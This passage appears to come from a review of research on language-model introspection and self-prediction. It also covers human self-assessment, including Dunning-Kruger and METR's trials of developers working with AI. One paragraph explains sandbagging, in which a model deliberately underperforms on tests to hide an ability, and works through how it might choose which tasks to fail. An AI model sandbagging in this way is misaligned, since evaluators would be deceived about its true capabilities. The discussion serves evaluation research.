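Lindsey defines introspection functionally, by how a report depends on a state, and leaves open what mechanism connects them. The report must be accurate, and it must change if the state changes. The state must affect the report through processes inside the model, not through text the model has already written. Finally, the model must register something about its state before reporting it, and not just turn a tendency to write "love" into the word "love". Lindsey admits he has only indirect evidence for this last requirement, which is close to Singh's second condition.

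Lindsey's definition is stricter than the one in Comsa and Shanahan's *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), which requires only that an internal state cause an accurate report of it. Song and colleagues rejected Comsa and Shanahan's definition.

A defender of Lindsey's definition can reply to Singh and colleagues that a general sense of irregularity is still information about the model's processing. Someone who feels dizzy may not know whether wine or illness is causing it, but she is right that she is dizzy. Likewise, a model that confuses an injection with a strange prompt has detected a disturbance but misjudged its cause. Singh and colleagues partly concede this, since they accept that a system could monitor its own states without knowing where they came from.

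The defender can also question whether people meet the stricter standard. Participants who picked the coloured dot they remembered best did not have to show that they had represented the memory as a memory. If Carruthers is right that people know their own decisions only by interpretation, many ordinary reports about decisions would fail a test that required direct inspection.

This reply persuasively defends calling injection detection a narrow kind of introspection, but the defence doesn't extend to anything else a model reports about itself. By a functional standard, each ability needs its own test, and detecting a large disturbance about a fifth of the time is no reason to trust the same model's account of how it added two numbers. Singh and colleagues also fairly object to the wording, because a phrase like "introspective awareness" suggests much more than the definition requires.

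### Finding the altered sentence

A narrow ability is less impressive if the information it uses is very easy to read. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, used a different task to measure how easy that information is to read. They gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, added a vector to its activations for one of them and asked which one. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. The question assumes that there was a change, so a tendency to answer yes or no can't affect the result.

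They also trained a simple classifier to find the sentence from the model's activations. It scored each of the nine positions by multiplying every activation by a learned weight and adding up the results, then picked the highest-scoring position. The researchers added the vector at the first layer, at four times the typical size of the model's activations.

| Stage of training | Classifier | Model's own answer |
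| --- | --- | --- |
| After 8.4 billion pieces of text | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released model, before chatbot training | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Early in training, the network already contained almost all the information needed to find the sentence, but the model's answers were no better than chance. Later, the model answered most questions correctly, while the classifier hardly improved. Some of the information was there even before training, since the classifier was right 37.2% of the time on a network with random weights.

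The injection leaves a trace that a very simple calculation can find, and the model may just have learned to use it during training. A correct answer in this task therefore doesn't require a general ability to inspect one's own processing. There may be no comparable trace to help the model answer a subtler question, such as how it combined an estimate of a sum with the sum's last digit. Rubin and colleagues don't know whether the model uses the same trace as the classifier, and they say their results don't rule out introspection.

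The released model's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7% when the change was made at layer 6 instead of the first layer. This is also a reason not to read too much into failures, since a model that does badly with one kind of injection may do well with another.

The comparison with the classifier also matters for Song and colleagues' definition, which requires a model to be more reliable than any method that takes no more computation and is available to a third party without special knowledge of the situation. The model fails this requirement when compared with the classifier, which read the activations at layer 24 of 64. An outsider could stop the network well before it produced an answer and still find the altered sentence more reliably than the model did.

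But the researchers first trained the classifier on 288 trials labeled with the right answer, which might count as special knowledge, while the model's prompt contained no solved examples. The outsider would also need access to the activations. An ordinary user sees only the nine sentences, which are the same wherever the researchers make the change, so the model's answer is her only evidence of where it was.

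## Language models predicting what they can do

In concept injection, researchers know what they put into the network, so they can mark the model's answer as right or wrong. When a model reports that it has thought of a number, they don't know the correct answer. But they can ask about the number many times and check whether the answers are consistent with each other, as they should be if the number exists.

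Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*. Each conversation began with a request to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 and keep it secret, followed by the model's reply that it had done so. The researchers then asked whether it was a particular number, such as 4, and the model had to answer yes or no. They asked about each of the ten numbers 200 times, using a new conversation for every question.

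Suppose a model picks 7 in 60% of conversations and 3 in the other 40%. It should then say yes to 7 60% of the time, yes to 3 40% of the time and no to everything else. The shares of yes answers add up to 100%, and they would do so however often the model picked each number:

P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1

This holds if the model has settled on one number before the question and answers truthfully. But seven of the 17 models never said yes, so their sums were 0. Only three models came within 0.2 of the correct sum, and the rest had sums of 0.64 or less. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models were judging how likely a guess was to be right, which would usually favor "no" for a number from 1 to 10.

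A sum close to 1 doesn't prove that a model had a number in mind either. One version of GPT-4o had a sum of 1.085 with numbers from 1 to 10, but 2.18 with numbers from 1 to 3 and almost 0 with numbers from 1 to 40. If it had picked one of three numbers, it could not have said yes to two of them on average. In the 1 to 10 range, it said yes to 7 about 60% of the time, and 7 is the number people tend to pick. It seems to have been judging whether 7 was a plausible answer.

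### Reasoning that supplies the number later

Reasoning models as a group did no better in this test, with sums between about 0 and 0.64. But they did much better when Huang and colleagues asked them to perform a mathematical trick. The model had to think of four numbers, repeat them to make eight, and then move or remove some of them over several steps, one of which was to set a number aside. The trick guarantees that the last number left matches the one set aside, whatever the four numbers were.

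Without a chain of thought, models gave the same answer for the two numbers in 0% to 26% of trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, succeeded in all 150 of its trials, and o3-mini in 145. But they could have done this without choosing four numbers at the start, because the questions about the two numbers came at the end. A model could make up four numbers in its chain of thought at that point and work through all the steps. Huang and colleagues consider this a workaround for the missing memory rather than evidence that the models have one.

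A third experiment is weaker evidence that memory is missing. GPT-4o had to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions about it, such as whether it was heavier than a cat. It avoided contradicting itself in only 13.5% of conversations, and in only 21% when the researchers told it the object at every step. Most of its contradictions must therefore have had a cause other than forgetting which object it had chosen.

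### A secret that is not in the text

A thought experiment in Shkolnikov (2026), *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, gives a more general reason to doubt that a model had already chosen the number it names in a guessing game. Researchers set the temperature to zero until the model confirms that it has chosen, so every run is identical up to that point, including the activations. They then raise the temperature and ask for the number, and the model answers 7 in one run and 4 in another. It can't have been holding a different number in each run, because nothing differed between the runs until the software picked the last piece of text.

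In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) develop a similar argument into a proof. Suppose a model has secretly chosen a four-letter word, and the player, who knows it has the form _a_e, guesses K. The model should say yes if the word is "lake" and no if it is "cave". But if the conversation has been the same in both games and the model has no other information, it is equally likely to say yes in both. The proof rules out a secret that varies between games with the same text, but it leaves open that a model might always choose "lake".

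Baldelli and colleagues tested this on four open models, with 50 games for each. After four turns, they copied the conversation several times. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, they asked whether its word was a given candidate. There were five candidates, including the word it had revealed. A model passed only if it confirmed that word and no other. The models passed in 2% to 12% of games.

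These were all reasoning models, which could have chosen a word in their chain of thought. But chat software usually discards the chain of thought after each reply, as the researchers did in this version of the test. When they kept it, the models passed in 82% to 98% of games. Having the model rewrite short private notes at every turn worked about as well (76% to 100%). The researchers also found the failure in chat products that used GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a newer model doesn't solve the problem if the software still discards the secret word.

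Baldelli and colleagues also tested the models outside word games by having them play a patient with a secret illness, as a medical student might ask them to do for practice. The models kept to one illness in 2% to 26% of conversations. In the rest, a student could answer well and still learn the wrong lesson, because the symptoms didn't come from a single illness.

*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment, in which models chose from ten numbers or ten named things. After each turn of a guessing game, the researchers asked the model in a separate copy of the conversation what it had chosen. Its answer changed at least once in 94% to 100% of games, depending on the model. With numbers, GPT-4o's answer changed on 43% of turns. Turning on reasoning made some models more consistent and others less so.

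Luo and colleagues describe this as a drift in the model's internal belief. Shkolnikov objects that the question shows only which item the model favours after reading it, so there may have been no earlier belief to drift. That is a good objection to their explanation, but it doesn't make the model's claim to have chosen something more credible.

Models can still hold some information that they haven't written down. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) reports that a model's activations settle on its eventual answer before the answer appears in the text, even when the answer is wrong. In the experiment that asked Claude to think of a sport, "soccer" was also detectable just before Claude wrote it. But a model has to hold such an answer only within a single reply, whereas it has to hold a secret number for a whole conversation.

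### Predicting success before a task

A model's claim that it can do something is easier to check, because researchers can ask it to try. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) gave models from three families 1,140 short programming tasks. They asked each model to estimate the probability that it would succeed at each task, and separately had it attempt the task. They did not let the models use a chain of thought, because a model could have solved the task there before giving its estimate.

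Every model overestimated its success rate. Most discriminated better than chance, so on average they gave higher probabilities to tasks they could do than to tasks they couldn't. Among the Claude models, the more capable ones overestimated themselves less and seemed to discriminate better. The Llama and GPT models showed no such trend, and several of them discriminated better than most of the Claude models.

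A model doesn't need introspection to predict better than chance which tasks it will succeed at. A task description that mentions an obscure library or lists many conditions looks difficult to anyone who can program. A model could learn from human writing which tasks people find hard and base its predictions on that, without any information about itself.

Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models' predictions improve during a longer task. They gave ten models 499 multi-step tasks that involved fixing real software. After each step, the model estimated its chance of succeeding at the whole task. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve, which at first improved their discrimination. But their confidence also rose gradually on tasks they would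 fail, and their discrimination ended up lower than at the start.

Reasoning models did about as well as the others or worse, although the researchers had expected them to do better. This makes it less likely that the ban on chains of thought explains the poor predictions in the first experiment.

### Learning when to decline

In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. The model could decline a contract or accept it, earning $1 if it succeeded and losing $1 if it failed. It had access to the results of earlier contracts. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model had a 50% chance of being able to do each one. On average, a model that accepted every contract would break even, while one that perfectly predicted which tasks it could do would make 50 cents per contract offered.

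Some models learned from their failures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted too many contracts at first, but by the fifth contract it was accepting about half, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed, and its profit stayed near zero. All the models kept predicting success more than half the time, even after seeing themselves fail about half the time.

Claude's profits rose even though it got no better at distinguishing the contracts it could do from those it couldn't. For example, suppose a model can do five of ten contracts. If it accepts all ten, it earns $5 and loses $5. If it accepts only the five it is most confident about, and four of them succeed, it makes $3. It ranks the contracts the same way in both cases but accepts fewer of them in the second.

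It also became choosier without lowering its predictions by much. Barkan and colleagues attribute this to risk aversion. If losing a dollar matters twice as much to someone as gaining one, a bet is worth taking only when the chance of success is above two thirds. A drop from 70% to 65% is then enough to change the decision. The researchers found that the models' decisions generally made sense given the probabilities they stated, but those probabilities were inaccurate.

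### Judging a finished solution

An agent that has finished a task has more evidence than one that has only read the description, so we might expect it to estimate its chance of success more accurately. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* with 100 difficult programming tasks and three models. One agent wrote a solution, and a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance that it was correct. The second agent could read the code but not run it. In another version, the second agent made its estimate before seeing any solution.

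| Model | Actual success | Average estimate after seeing the solution | Discrimination before seeing it | Discrimination after seeing it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the solution didn't help any of the models tell successes from failures and may have made them worse at it, though with only 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the agent from what makes the task difficult. On one task, an agent predicted a 45% chance of success because it expected a necessary detail to be hard to find. An agent that saw the finished code thought the logic was sound and predicted 82%, but the code was wrong.

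Gemini's figure of 77% is actually an improvement. Before seeing the solutions, its estimates averaged 99%, although only 22% of the attempts succeeded.

Asking the agents to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced their overestimation by up to 15 percentage points. GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount whether the solution was right or wrong, so lowering every original estimate by a fixed amount would have worked about as well. Claude's and Gemini's estimates fell further when the solution was wrong, which suggests that the search found real problems, but the evidence for this difference is weak.

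In these estimates, the agent is judging the work of another agent that runs on the same model, rather than reporting on an attempt it has just made. It has no access to the activations that produced the code, and a different model or a human programmer could review the same evidence. The experiment therefore shows how well a model can check work like its own, not how well it can introspect.

### What a wrong prediction costs

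Overestimation is expensive when failure costs something. Suppose an agent can take a bet that pays +1 if it succeeds at a task and −1 if it fails. If p is its chance of success, the bet is worth:

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

An agent that believes it has a 77% chance of success values the bet at +0.54, so it accepts. If its real chance is 22%, the bet is worth −0.56. Over 100 such bets, it would expect to gain 54 but would lose 56 on average.

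We could correct this agent by subtracting 55 percentage points from each estimate. It would then turn down nearly every bet and stop losing money, but it would also miss the 22 tasks it could do. To earn anything from those, it has to tell them apart from the other 78, and Gemini's discrimination of 0.51 is almost no help. An agent with the same overestimation but good discrimination could make money after the correction, just as Anna's quiz ratings were still useful after we subtracted 26 points.

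The size of the correction also differs between models. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) gave three open models only descriptions of tasks that involve typing commands into a computer, such as setting up a server, and asked them to predict their success. GLM-5.2 is a large model, while the other two are small enough to run on a personal computer. The table shows each model's success rate on a single attempt and by how many percentage points the model overestimated it.

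| Model | Success, easier set | Overestimation | Success, harder set | Overestimation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 13 | 62.3% | 15 |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 22 | 31.5% | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 38 | 21.6% | 41 |

The models lowered their predictions for harder tasks, but not quite enough. People do something similar on hard quizzes, and Moore and Healy showed that sensible guessing can produce this pattern. It may also explain the weaker models' larger errors, since the tasks were harder for them. But if a model had a good record of its past performance, sensible guessing would not explain predictions that were 41 points too high on average.

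A model's prediction of its own success may depend little on which model makes it. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both estimated their chance of success at 88%, but GLM-5.2 succeeded on 26 of 32 attempts (81%) and Qwen3.5-9B failed all 32. Suvarna and colleagues picked this task as an example, so it isn't typical of the whole set, but the result is what we would expect if both models based their predictions on the task description and had little information about their own abilities.

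### Predicting one's own answers

Researchers began asking models about their own knowledge before agents could do tasks like these. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues asked models for the probability that they knew the answer to a question. According to Kaddour and colleagues, this work showed that models can predict which questions they will answer correctly.

A model can also predict how it will behave, as well as how well it will perform. In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict features of their own answers. They compared these predictions with other models' predictions of the same answers, an early use of the observer test in AI research, and concluded that a model has some privileged access to its own behaviour. But Song, Hu and Mahowald's objection about similar models also applies here, because a model may predict itself well just by responding to a question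 as it usually does.

In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) made such comparisons without first training the models for them. Their test, Introspect-Bench, has four kinds of task. In one, a model predicts a particular word of its answer, such as the fifth, before writing it. In another, it reads an ethical dilemma and predicts which of two actions it would choose after reasoning about it. In the third, it tries to identify which of several similar questions led to one of its answers. In the fourth, it tries to guess a secret word from clues it wrote in a separate conversation.

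On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. A difference this large would be unlikely by chance alone (p = 0.021). But the comparison was with an average of other models, so the best of the others might still predict a model as well as it predicts itself.

For the dilemmas, the researchers also asked for an immediate choice without mentioning prediction. If a model predicted itself only by reacting in its usual way, its prediction should match this immediate choice. GPT-5.2's predictions were closer to the choices it made after reasoning than its immediate choices were, so it seems to have had some information about where its reasoning would lead.

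Asking a person what she would decide after careful thought may make her think more carefully. Naphade and colleagues suggest that something similar happens in models. In Qwen3-32B, asking for a prediction spread the model's attention more widely over the text of the dilemma, which they think led to a broader analysis. If so, the model may have predicted what it would choose after reasoning by doing some of that reasoning, rather than by observing a tendency in itself.

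They also found that a model can learn to predict itself as a side effect of other training. They trained a small model to begin its answers to certain questions with particular words. It became better at reporting what its first word would be, even though it had no practice at predicting. The report may come from stored knowledge, as with the models that learned Macbeth's taste in flats from his choices.

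### Denying an ability

Models also sometimes underrate what they can do, but in these experiments they did so less often than they overrated it. Kaddour and colleagues found that models had put their chance of success below 30% in 11% of the attempts that succeeded, and at 70% or higher in 62% of the attempts that failed.

The clearest underestimates came from Claude Opus 4.5 when it reviewed attempts that were still in progress. Its average estimate of the chance of success was 58% a quarter of the way through, 37% halfway and 17% after three quarters, below the true success rate of 27%. Its confidence fell slightly more on attempts that went on to succeed (by 46 points) than on those that failed (by 38). The drop in confidence therefore brought its average closer to the true rate for a while, but didn't help identify which attempts would fail.

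A model may also deny an ability because of its training. Gemma detected planted concepts far more often after researchers removed the pattern of activations behind its refusals, so it had earlier been denying something it could do. GPT-4.1 often refused to perform the mathematical trick with four secret numbers because nobody had given it any numbers. Huang and colleagues count these refusals as mistakes, since the model was supposed to think of its own numbers, but refusing was arguably more honest than claiming to have four numbers in mind, as other models did.

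It isn't always clear whether a model has an ability. Tmax-9B solved 55% of the easier command-line tasks on a single attempt, but 84% when it had 32 attempts and needed only one to succeed. If it had said that it couldn't do a task that it solves once in 32 tries, it would have been wrong, because it sometimes succeeds, but nearly right about any single attempt. A useful question about ability therefore has to specify how many attempts the model gets.

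### Why evaluators don't just ask

People who need to know what a model can do usually test it. Asking the model would take much less work, but its estimates of its own ability are typically too high, and the size of the error varies too much for a single correction to fix. In the two 2026 studies of agents, the average estimate ranged from 77 percentage points too high (Gemini, before it saw a solution) to 10 points too low (Claude, late in a task). Claude's estimates were too high earlier in the same tasks.

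Tests can also mislead, because a model might deliberately do badly to hide an ability, which is called sandbagging. Barkan and colleagues point out that poor self-knowledge makes sandbagging harder to do convincingly. Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 tasks but believes it can solve 90, and wants to score 45. It might deliberately fail half of the tasks it thinks it can solve. If those include half of the tasks it really can solve, it will score only 30. Evaluators who know roughly what to expect might find that suspiciously low. A model with more accurate self-knowledge could choose its score more precisely.

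Even when evaluators look at actual work, they may have a model judge it. For example, an AI company could have its own model read the records of its research projects and rate how much of the work that model had led. Suppose the company did this twice, six months apart, and the model's share rose sharply.

A model that rates a record of what people and AI systems did on a project is judging as an observer, using evidence that others can also read. This differs from introspection because the model has no access to the activations behind that work, even if an identical model did it. A manager is in much the same position when she assesses a report that she wrote last year and no longer remembers writing.

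Such a rating can still be biased. When Kaddour and colleagues had models review each other's code, GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own solutions 23 percentage points higher than another model's, but Gemini rated GPT's solutions 19 points higher than its own, so we can't assume that a model will favour itself. If the rater was equally generous both times, the model's share would look too large, but that bias would not easily explain a sharp rise. Some of the rise could come from the company switching to a newer rating model in between, or from more detailed records of what the model had done.

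To check for these problems, researchers could have people rate a sample of the same records without seeing the model's ratings, and have one model rate the records from both dates. They can't check an introspective report this way.

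## People judging their own performance with AI help

A student who takes a test with a chatbot's help has to judge the chatbot's reasoning as well as her own to estimate how she did. Many people misjudge their scores even when they work alone. In the best-known study of this, *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), Kruger and Dunning gave Cornell students tests of humour, logic and grammar and asked them how they compared with other students.

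For the humour test, 65 students rated 30 jokes, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of professional comedians. The lowest-scoring quarter ranked at the 12th percentile on average, meaning they did better than about 12% of the students, but they put their own sense of humour at the 58th percentile. The table shows the other three tests, in which students also estimated how their score would rank.

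| Test | Students | Lowest quarter, actual percentile | Lowest quarter, believed | Top quarter, actual percentile | Top quarter, believed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law-school logic questions | 45 | 12 | 62 | 86 | 68 |
| Grammar | 84 | 10 | 61 | 89 | 70 |
| Logic problems with cards | 140 | 13 | 53 | 90 | 79 |

Kruger and Dunning argue that people who lack a skill have a "dual burden". They make mistakes, and they can't see them because noticing them takes the same skill. Someone who doesn't know a rule of grammar will break it and then find nothing wrong with the sentence.

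The students mainly overrated their rank. On the law-school questions, they estimated their scores fairly accurately on average, believing they had 13.3 out of 20 right when they had 12.9. The lowest-scoring quarter thought they had 14.2 right when they had 9.6, but the top quarter underestimated their scores.

### How luck can produce the same graph

Critics object that the pattern could appear even if poor performers judged themselves as accurately as anyone else. Suppose eight students take a 20-question test. Over many tests, four would average 12 and the other four would average 13. On this test, luck changes the scores in each group by −4, −1, +1 and +4. The first group scores 8, 11, 13 and 16, and the second scores 9, 12, 14 and 17.

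If we ranked the students by skill, the first group would fill the lower half, with an average percentile of 25, and the second group would fill the upper half, with an average of 75. Suppose all eight know which half they belong to, but estimate their own percentile as that half's average plus 15 points. The first group then puts itself at 40 and the second at 90. Now we sort the students by score, as Kruger and Dunning did.

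| Quarter | Scores | Actual percentile | Believed percentile | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest | 8, 9 | 12.5 | 65 | +52.5 |
| Second | 11, 12 | 37.5 | 65 | +27.5 |
| Third | 13, 14 | 62.5 | 65 | +2.5 |
| Top | 16, 17 | 87.5 | 65 | −22.5 |

Every quarter contains one student from each group, so the average belief is always 65. The lowest quarter therefore seems to overrate itself greatly and the top quarter to underrate itself, although all eight students overrate their skill by exactly 15 points. The real students' beliefs were almost as uniform. According to Scientific American, the lowest scorers put themselves at 62 and the highest at 68.

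*The Dunning-Kruger Effect is Autocorrelation* explains that the supposed effect is the gap between two lines on a graph, one for students' actual scores and one for their beliefs about how they did. A student's score determines which quarter she is placed in, and it is also subtracted from her belief to get the gap. Bad luck on the test therefore moves her into the lowest quarter and widens her gap at the same time.

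Kruger and Dunning knew about this problem and replied that luck alone would make the errors at the top and bottom equally large, but the lowest quarter's errors were nearly four times as large as the top quarter's. However, a shared tendency to feel above average increases the error at the bottom and reduces it at the top. If our eight students had added 22.5 points instead of 15, the errors would have been +60 and −15, a ratio of four to one.

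Luck matters much more in this example than it probably does in a real test, because the students' skills are almost equal. The example shows only that the graph can't prove a deficit in self-judgement. It would help to give the eight students a second test, sort them by their first scores, and compare their beliefs with their second scores. Luck on the first test wouldn't carry over, so every quarter's expected percentile would be 50, and the students in each quarter would overrate themselves by an average of 15 points.

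### Evidence for a real deficit

Kruger and Dunning also collected evidence that is harder to explain by luck. A few weeks after the grammar test, they asked students who had scored in the lowest and top quarters to grade five other students' tests. The grades correlated with the true scores at 0.37 for the lowest quarter and 0.66 for the top quarter. A student's bad luck on her own test doesn't affect how well she grades someone else's. The size of the difference is uncertain because there were only 36 graders, but we would expect such a difference if people need to know grammar to judge whether an answer is grammatical.

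After the test with cards, half of the students had a short lesson in logic. Those in the lowest quarter had solved an average of 0.3 problems out of ten. Before the lesson they believed they had solved 5.3, and afterwards 1.0. Students in the lowest quarter who had no lesson raised their estimate from 5.8 to 6.3. Nobody's score changed between the two estimates, so luck can't explain the drop.

This is good evidence that people sometimes need a skill to see that they lack it, but the case is extreme. The students who got nearly everything wrong but thought they had got half right were probably following a mistaken rule that seemed sensible to them. The lesson then more or less gave them the answers. Someone who does badly because she is slow or careless might be well aware of it.

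Another of their measures is less convincing. They counted how many of their own answers students correctly marked as right or wrong, and found that this count correlated with test scores at 0.75. But a student who marks all ten of her answers as right gets a perfect count if they are all right and zero if they are all wrong. The count therefore mixes how much students overestimate themselves with how well they can tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

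Later researchers have disagreed about how much of the effect is real. Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski argued in 2020 that it is mostly a statistical artefact. *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2021 study in which Jansen and colleagues took up this objection and repeated the original tests with more than 3,000 people. Low performers struggled to estimate their accuracy in verbal and logical reasoning, and high performers slightly underestimated theirs. Most likely, some poor performers do judge themselves less accurately, but luck and shared optimism make the difference look larger than it is.

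### Law-school problems with a chatbot

Fernandes and colleagues gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), the same ones Jansen had used. ChatGPT, running the model GPT-4o, was open beside each problem, and participants had to consult it at least once before answering.

Before they started, participants expected on average to solve 15.96 problems with the chatbot and 11.64 without it, a gain of 4.3. They actually solved 12.98, about three more than people in the earlier study who had worked alone, so the chatbot helped, but less than they expected. After working through all 20 problems, they still overestimated their performance, believing they had solved 16.50.

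They also expected that the chatbot on its own would solve 16.54, almost exactly what they later claimed for themselves. Perhaps many of them estimated their own score by thinking about how good ChatGPT is. Averages can't show that individuals did this, but it would fit how they worked. Most participants pasted in the question and accepted the answer without much checking, according to *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025).

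Fernandes and colleagues report that the usual link between skill and self-judgement disappeared when people had AI help. This finding comes from a statistical model, and the change looks less dramatic in the raw averages. The table compares these averages with Kruger and Dunning's results on their own set of 20 law-school questions.

| Group | Score | Believed score | Overestimation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
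| No AI, lowest quarter | 9.6 | 14.2 | 4.6 |
| No AI, top quarter | 16.9 | 14.0 | −2.9 |
| With ChatGPT, lowest group | 10.8 | 15.3 | 4.5 |
| With ChatGPT, top group | 16.0 | 17.7 | 1.7 |

The lowest scorers with ChatGPT still overestimated themselves the most. This is consistent with the model, because luck alone would produce this pattern, as it did for the eight students. The clearest change was among the top scorers, who now overestimated themselves too. Scores also bunched together, with 136 of the 246 participants scoring 14, 15 or 16. When most people submit roughly what the chatbot suggests, their scores are a poor measure of their own skill, and there is less of a link to find.

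Comparing participants with people from an earlier study was a weakness, so the researchers ran a second experiment with 452 people, some with AI and some without, and promised a bonus for accurate estimates. Dolan reports that the group with AI again scored higher and overestimated its performance, by similar amounts at every skill level, while the group without AI showed the classic pattern. Participants with AI were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Dolan mentions the illusion of explanatory depth as a possible reason, since a chatbot's fluent explanation can make readers feel they have understood the problem.

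In the first experiment, people with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident and judged their scores less accurately.

GPT-4o alone outscored the people who used it, because they sometimes rejected its right answers and sometimes accepted its wrong ones. This matters for anyone who wants to learn about AI from its users, since their scores understated what GPT-4o could do and they overestimated how well they had scored.

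Both figures would change with a different model. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) reports that a newer language model answered every question on an official LSAT correctly. Someone who copied that model's answers and guessed that she had 17 out of 20 right would be underestimating her score.

AI help doesn't always lead people to overestimate themselves. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their score on a six-question final test. All five groups underestimated their scores on average, by 0.93 questions in the group without AI and 0.53 in the group that simply had an AI assistant. The differences between groups were small enough to be due to chance. Discrimination was also similar, at 0.75 without AI and 0.70 with the assistant.

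### METR's trial with experienced developers

It is harder for people to check whether AI makes them faster than to check how well they did on a test. They can compare test answers with an answer key, but they can't observe how long a task they did with AI would have taken without it.

Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, made this comparison for programmers in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years, and paid them $150 an hour to carry on with their normal work.

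Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. After the forecasts, the researchers flipped a simulated coin for each task to decide whether the developer could use AI on it. This split the tasks into groups of 136 and 110. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked or none. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The work took place between February and June 2025.

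The researchers wanted to estimate this quantity:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI not allowed) − 1

A value of −0.5 would mean that tasks took half as long with AI. Because tasks were assigned by coin flip, the two groups should differ only by chance in everything except AI. By the developers' own forecasts, the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder. The researchers corrected for this, which reduced the difference in time from 34% to 19%.

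| Source | Effect of AI on time | A task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 119 minutes |

Developers thought that AI had cut the time their work took by a fifth, when it had increased that time by about as much. Their estimate had changed by only four percentage points after months of using AI. The outside experts' estimates were even less accurate, so the developers did better in this version of the observer test.

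The developers had a fair idea of which tasks would take long. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. The researchers relied on the developers' own reports of how many minutes each task took, but they also recorded screens, and alternative measures gave similar results. So the developers could report usable times for single tasks and still be wrong about how AI had changed those times. Ericsson and Simon would have expected this, since a developer can remember when she started and stopped but has to infer the effect of a tool.

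Developers may infer that AI sped them up because the work felt easier. Some developers in the trial told the researchers that working with AI took less effort. If people judge durations partly by how hard the work felt, as experiments on reaction times suggest, an easier hour might seem shorter. Developers with AI also spent less of their time writing code and more of it prompting, waiting, reviewing the output and doing nothing visible. This explanation is a guess, and the trial wasn't designed to test it.

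Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Developers relied on AI too much because they were too optimistic about it. They knew their projects extremely well, which left AI less to add. The projects were large, averaging over a million lines of code. The AI was unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. It also lacked the unwritten knowledge that long-standing contributors share. Most of these reasons would not apply to a beginner or a small new project. Becker and colleagues warned against concluding that AI slows down most developers, or that it would keep slowing down the ones they studied.

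### Why METR changed its design

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. It included ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Effect of AI on time | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the original 16, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

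METR calls its later data "only very weak evidence" for the size of any change in AI's effect on developers' speed. AI appeared to have gone from slowing the original developers down to speeding them up, but both of the later confidence intervals include zero. Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged participation further. Developers who ran several AI agents at once couldn't easily tell how long any one task had taken.

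Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length. AI would save 10% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two, for an overall saving of 26%. If she keeps those two out of the experiment because she dreads a coin flip that could make her do them without AI, METR will measure a saving of 10%.

METR concludes that its estimates are probably too low, and that developers in early 2026 were likely benefiting more from AI than a year before. The argument is plausible, but it depends on developers knowing which tasks AI helps with most. If they had no idea, withholding tasks would shrink the sample without biasing it. The first trial showed that developers overestimated how much AI helped on average, but it did not measure whether they could tell which tasks it helped with. They may be much better at that. A developer who has watched AI finish in two hours what would take her 20 is unlikely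 to be wrong that it saved her time.

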